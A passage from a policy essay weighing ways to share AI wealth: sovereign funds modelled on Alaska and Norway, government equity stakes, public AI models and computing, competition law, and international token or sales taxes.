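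Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a milder version, in which each leading AI company gives 5% of its equity. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these stakes at about $800 billion and describe the plan as a trust that the government would use up. If the shares gained 10% a year and the government sold a tenth of the original holding each year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion in ten years and have nothing left. If it instead kept a permanent fund, as Hill and Menke prefer, and spent 5% of it each year, it would raise only about $490 billion in that time but still own shares worth $1.24 trillion.

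California Governor Gavin Newsom has also called for a national fund with a "major stake in the new economy" (Cooper, 2026, *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California*). All of these are still proposals.

### Can the government take the money back?

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, fear that a state could stop such payments if it no longer needed its people. Defenders answer that a constitution can protect a fund, that people can hold shares themselves, and that voters punish politicians who cut a popular programme.

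Alaska has tested some of this. Its constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on an ordinary law. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings for the state budget. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend in 2016, cutting it from an expected $2,050 or so to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year and the governor can veto the amount. The old formula is still in state law, but the legislature now sets the amount each year.

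Voters did react. Walker ended his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost, but the legislature would not pay for it. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, but was back to $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,300 at 2025 prices.

The constitution protected the fund, but one official could quickly halve the payments. This supports the critics more than the defenders, although no governor has dared to abolish the dividend. The money withheld from dividends also went mostly to schools, health care and other services that Alaskans use, and the main alternative was a tax. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so the state was already partly independent of its residents' work, as the critics fear, yet elections still limited what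 it did. The case can't show what would happen if elections stopped working.

Norway's experience suggests that a constitutional clause is not essential. Its spending rule is only a guideline that parliament could drop, but governments have broadly kept to it since 2001. Sanders's bill is closer to Alaska's dividend, because Congress would have to approve the payout every year.

Giving people their own shares would make the income harder to stop, but owners can sell. Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who understood their value. When Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it set up corporations whose shares the owners could not sell, and it later extended the ban unless shareholders voted to lift it. The ban kept ownership dispersed, but it also prevented shareholders who urgently needed money from selling.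 No form of ownership is completely safe, because a legislature that can halve the value of existing AI shares, as Sanders proposes, could later do the same to citizens' shares.

### When the government is the shareholder

The Trump administration has already begun buying stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals worth around $30 billion. The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The value of that stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion. Taxpayers have made a lot of money on it, but a yearly payment based on its value would have been very unstable.

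Ownership also gives a government conflicting interests. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns stock in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. The American Action Forum, a think tank he leads, adds that the government may protect established companies from new ones.

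A president can put pressure on a company without the government owning shares in it. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that in November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly under intense White House lobbying. The government owned no Nvidia shares, but Trump said the day after Huang's reinstatement that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake. If the government had held half the votes, it could have decided the matter itself.

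Sanders's bill includes safeguards against this danger. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. No more than four could belong to one party, the president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. But the president would choose all seven from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held all three offices, its four commissioners could control the fund's votes in every leading AI company. That might make it easier for an elected leader to join forces with a top AI company, which is one of the most likely routes in the Forethought estimate.

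Norway avoids the problem by giving up most control. Its fund invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of the votes in a listed company, so no Norwegian minister can use it to run the country's businesses. An American fund on this model would be safer than Sanders's but would do little to steer AI at home. It seems better to have the public fund collect dividends and courts and regulators set the rules than to have one commission do both.

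### Public models and computing

A government can also build AI itself. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data anyone can inspect. California's 2025 law on AI safety set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use. Britain instead has a £500 million fund that invests in private AI start-ups.

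These projects share access and some control, but they pay nobody an income. They also cost a lot to maintain. Britain's £500 million is about $675 million. The Congressional Research Service cites nearly $600 billion in American AI investment for 2026, and at that rate investors would spend Britain's sum in roughly ten hours. No public project of that size could match the best private models for long.

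A publicly owned AI model may not need to match the most advanced models. A benefit office can use a much less capable one to sort letters or explain a debt notice, and an auditor could test a public model without asking a company's permission. The risk is that ministers decide what the model may say, as China's government does with DeepSeek on Tiananmen Square. Universities or an independent body like a public broadcaster could run the model at some distance from ministers, though they would still depend on the government for money.

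### Making companies compete

Competition law can spread the gains without any tax or fund, because rivals with similar products push prices down and customers keep the difference.

Authorities can break up a company or make it give rivals access to something they need. In September 2025, an American judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search ordered it to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In AI, an access duty might stop a company that rents out computing power from charging rival developers more than it charges its own developers. Regulators would have to set a price low enough for rivals to benefit but high enough that companies still have good reason to build data centres.

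Sanders's bill would make large companies separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. This would make the AI business easier to tax, but it would create no new competitor, so a company that dominated AI would still do so.

Public ownership could weaken voters' support for competition. If breaking up the leading companies reduced their value by 20%, Sanders's fund would lose $1.4 trillion, and the yearly payment would drop by about $200 per person. Voters might therefore have a reason to defend a monopoly, even if its higher prices cost them more than that.

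Competition gives customers a choice of suppliers, but it does not replace lost wages or give customers a vote on how the technology develops. More rivals could also increase the pressure on companies to remove people from decisions.

### Income that crosses borders

Money moves more easily than workers do. Newsom opposed a union's plan for a one-time 5% tax on the assets of California's billionaires, partly because he thinks rich people look for the state with the lowest taxes. He wants a national tax instead.

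Countries have the same problem. In a report for Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell proposes an international tax on tokens. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports that he does not want Britain to act alone, because British companies would pay a tax that their foreign rivals avoid and Britain would have to audit AI developers in the United States and China.

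Countries can cooperate on tax, but agreements are fragile. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. In January 2026, after American pressure, they exempted companies with US headquarters from the main rules.

A tax on sales is harder to escape, because a company pays it wherever its customers are. Britain could tax AI subscriptions sold to British households even if the developer had no office there. Taxes on ownership need other protections. Sanders's bill would still apply to a company that moved abroad if it kept its American management or most of the same shareholders, but a new AI company could avoid the tax by starting in another country.

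Even if his fund worked, it would pay only Americans, although the companies' customers and the workers they displace live all over the world. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American model would get nothing. The Philippines could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway does, but it would have to pay the market price without Norway's oil money.
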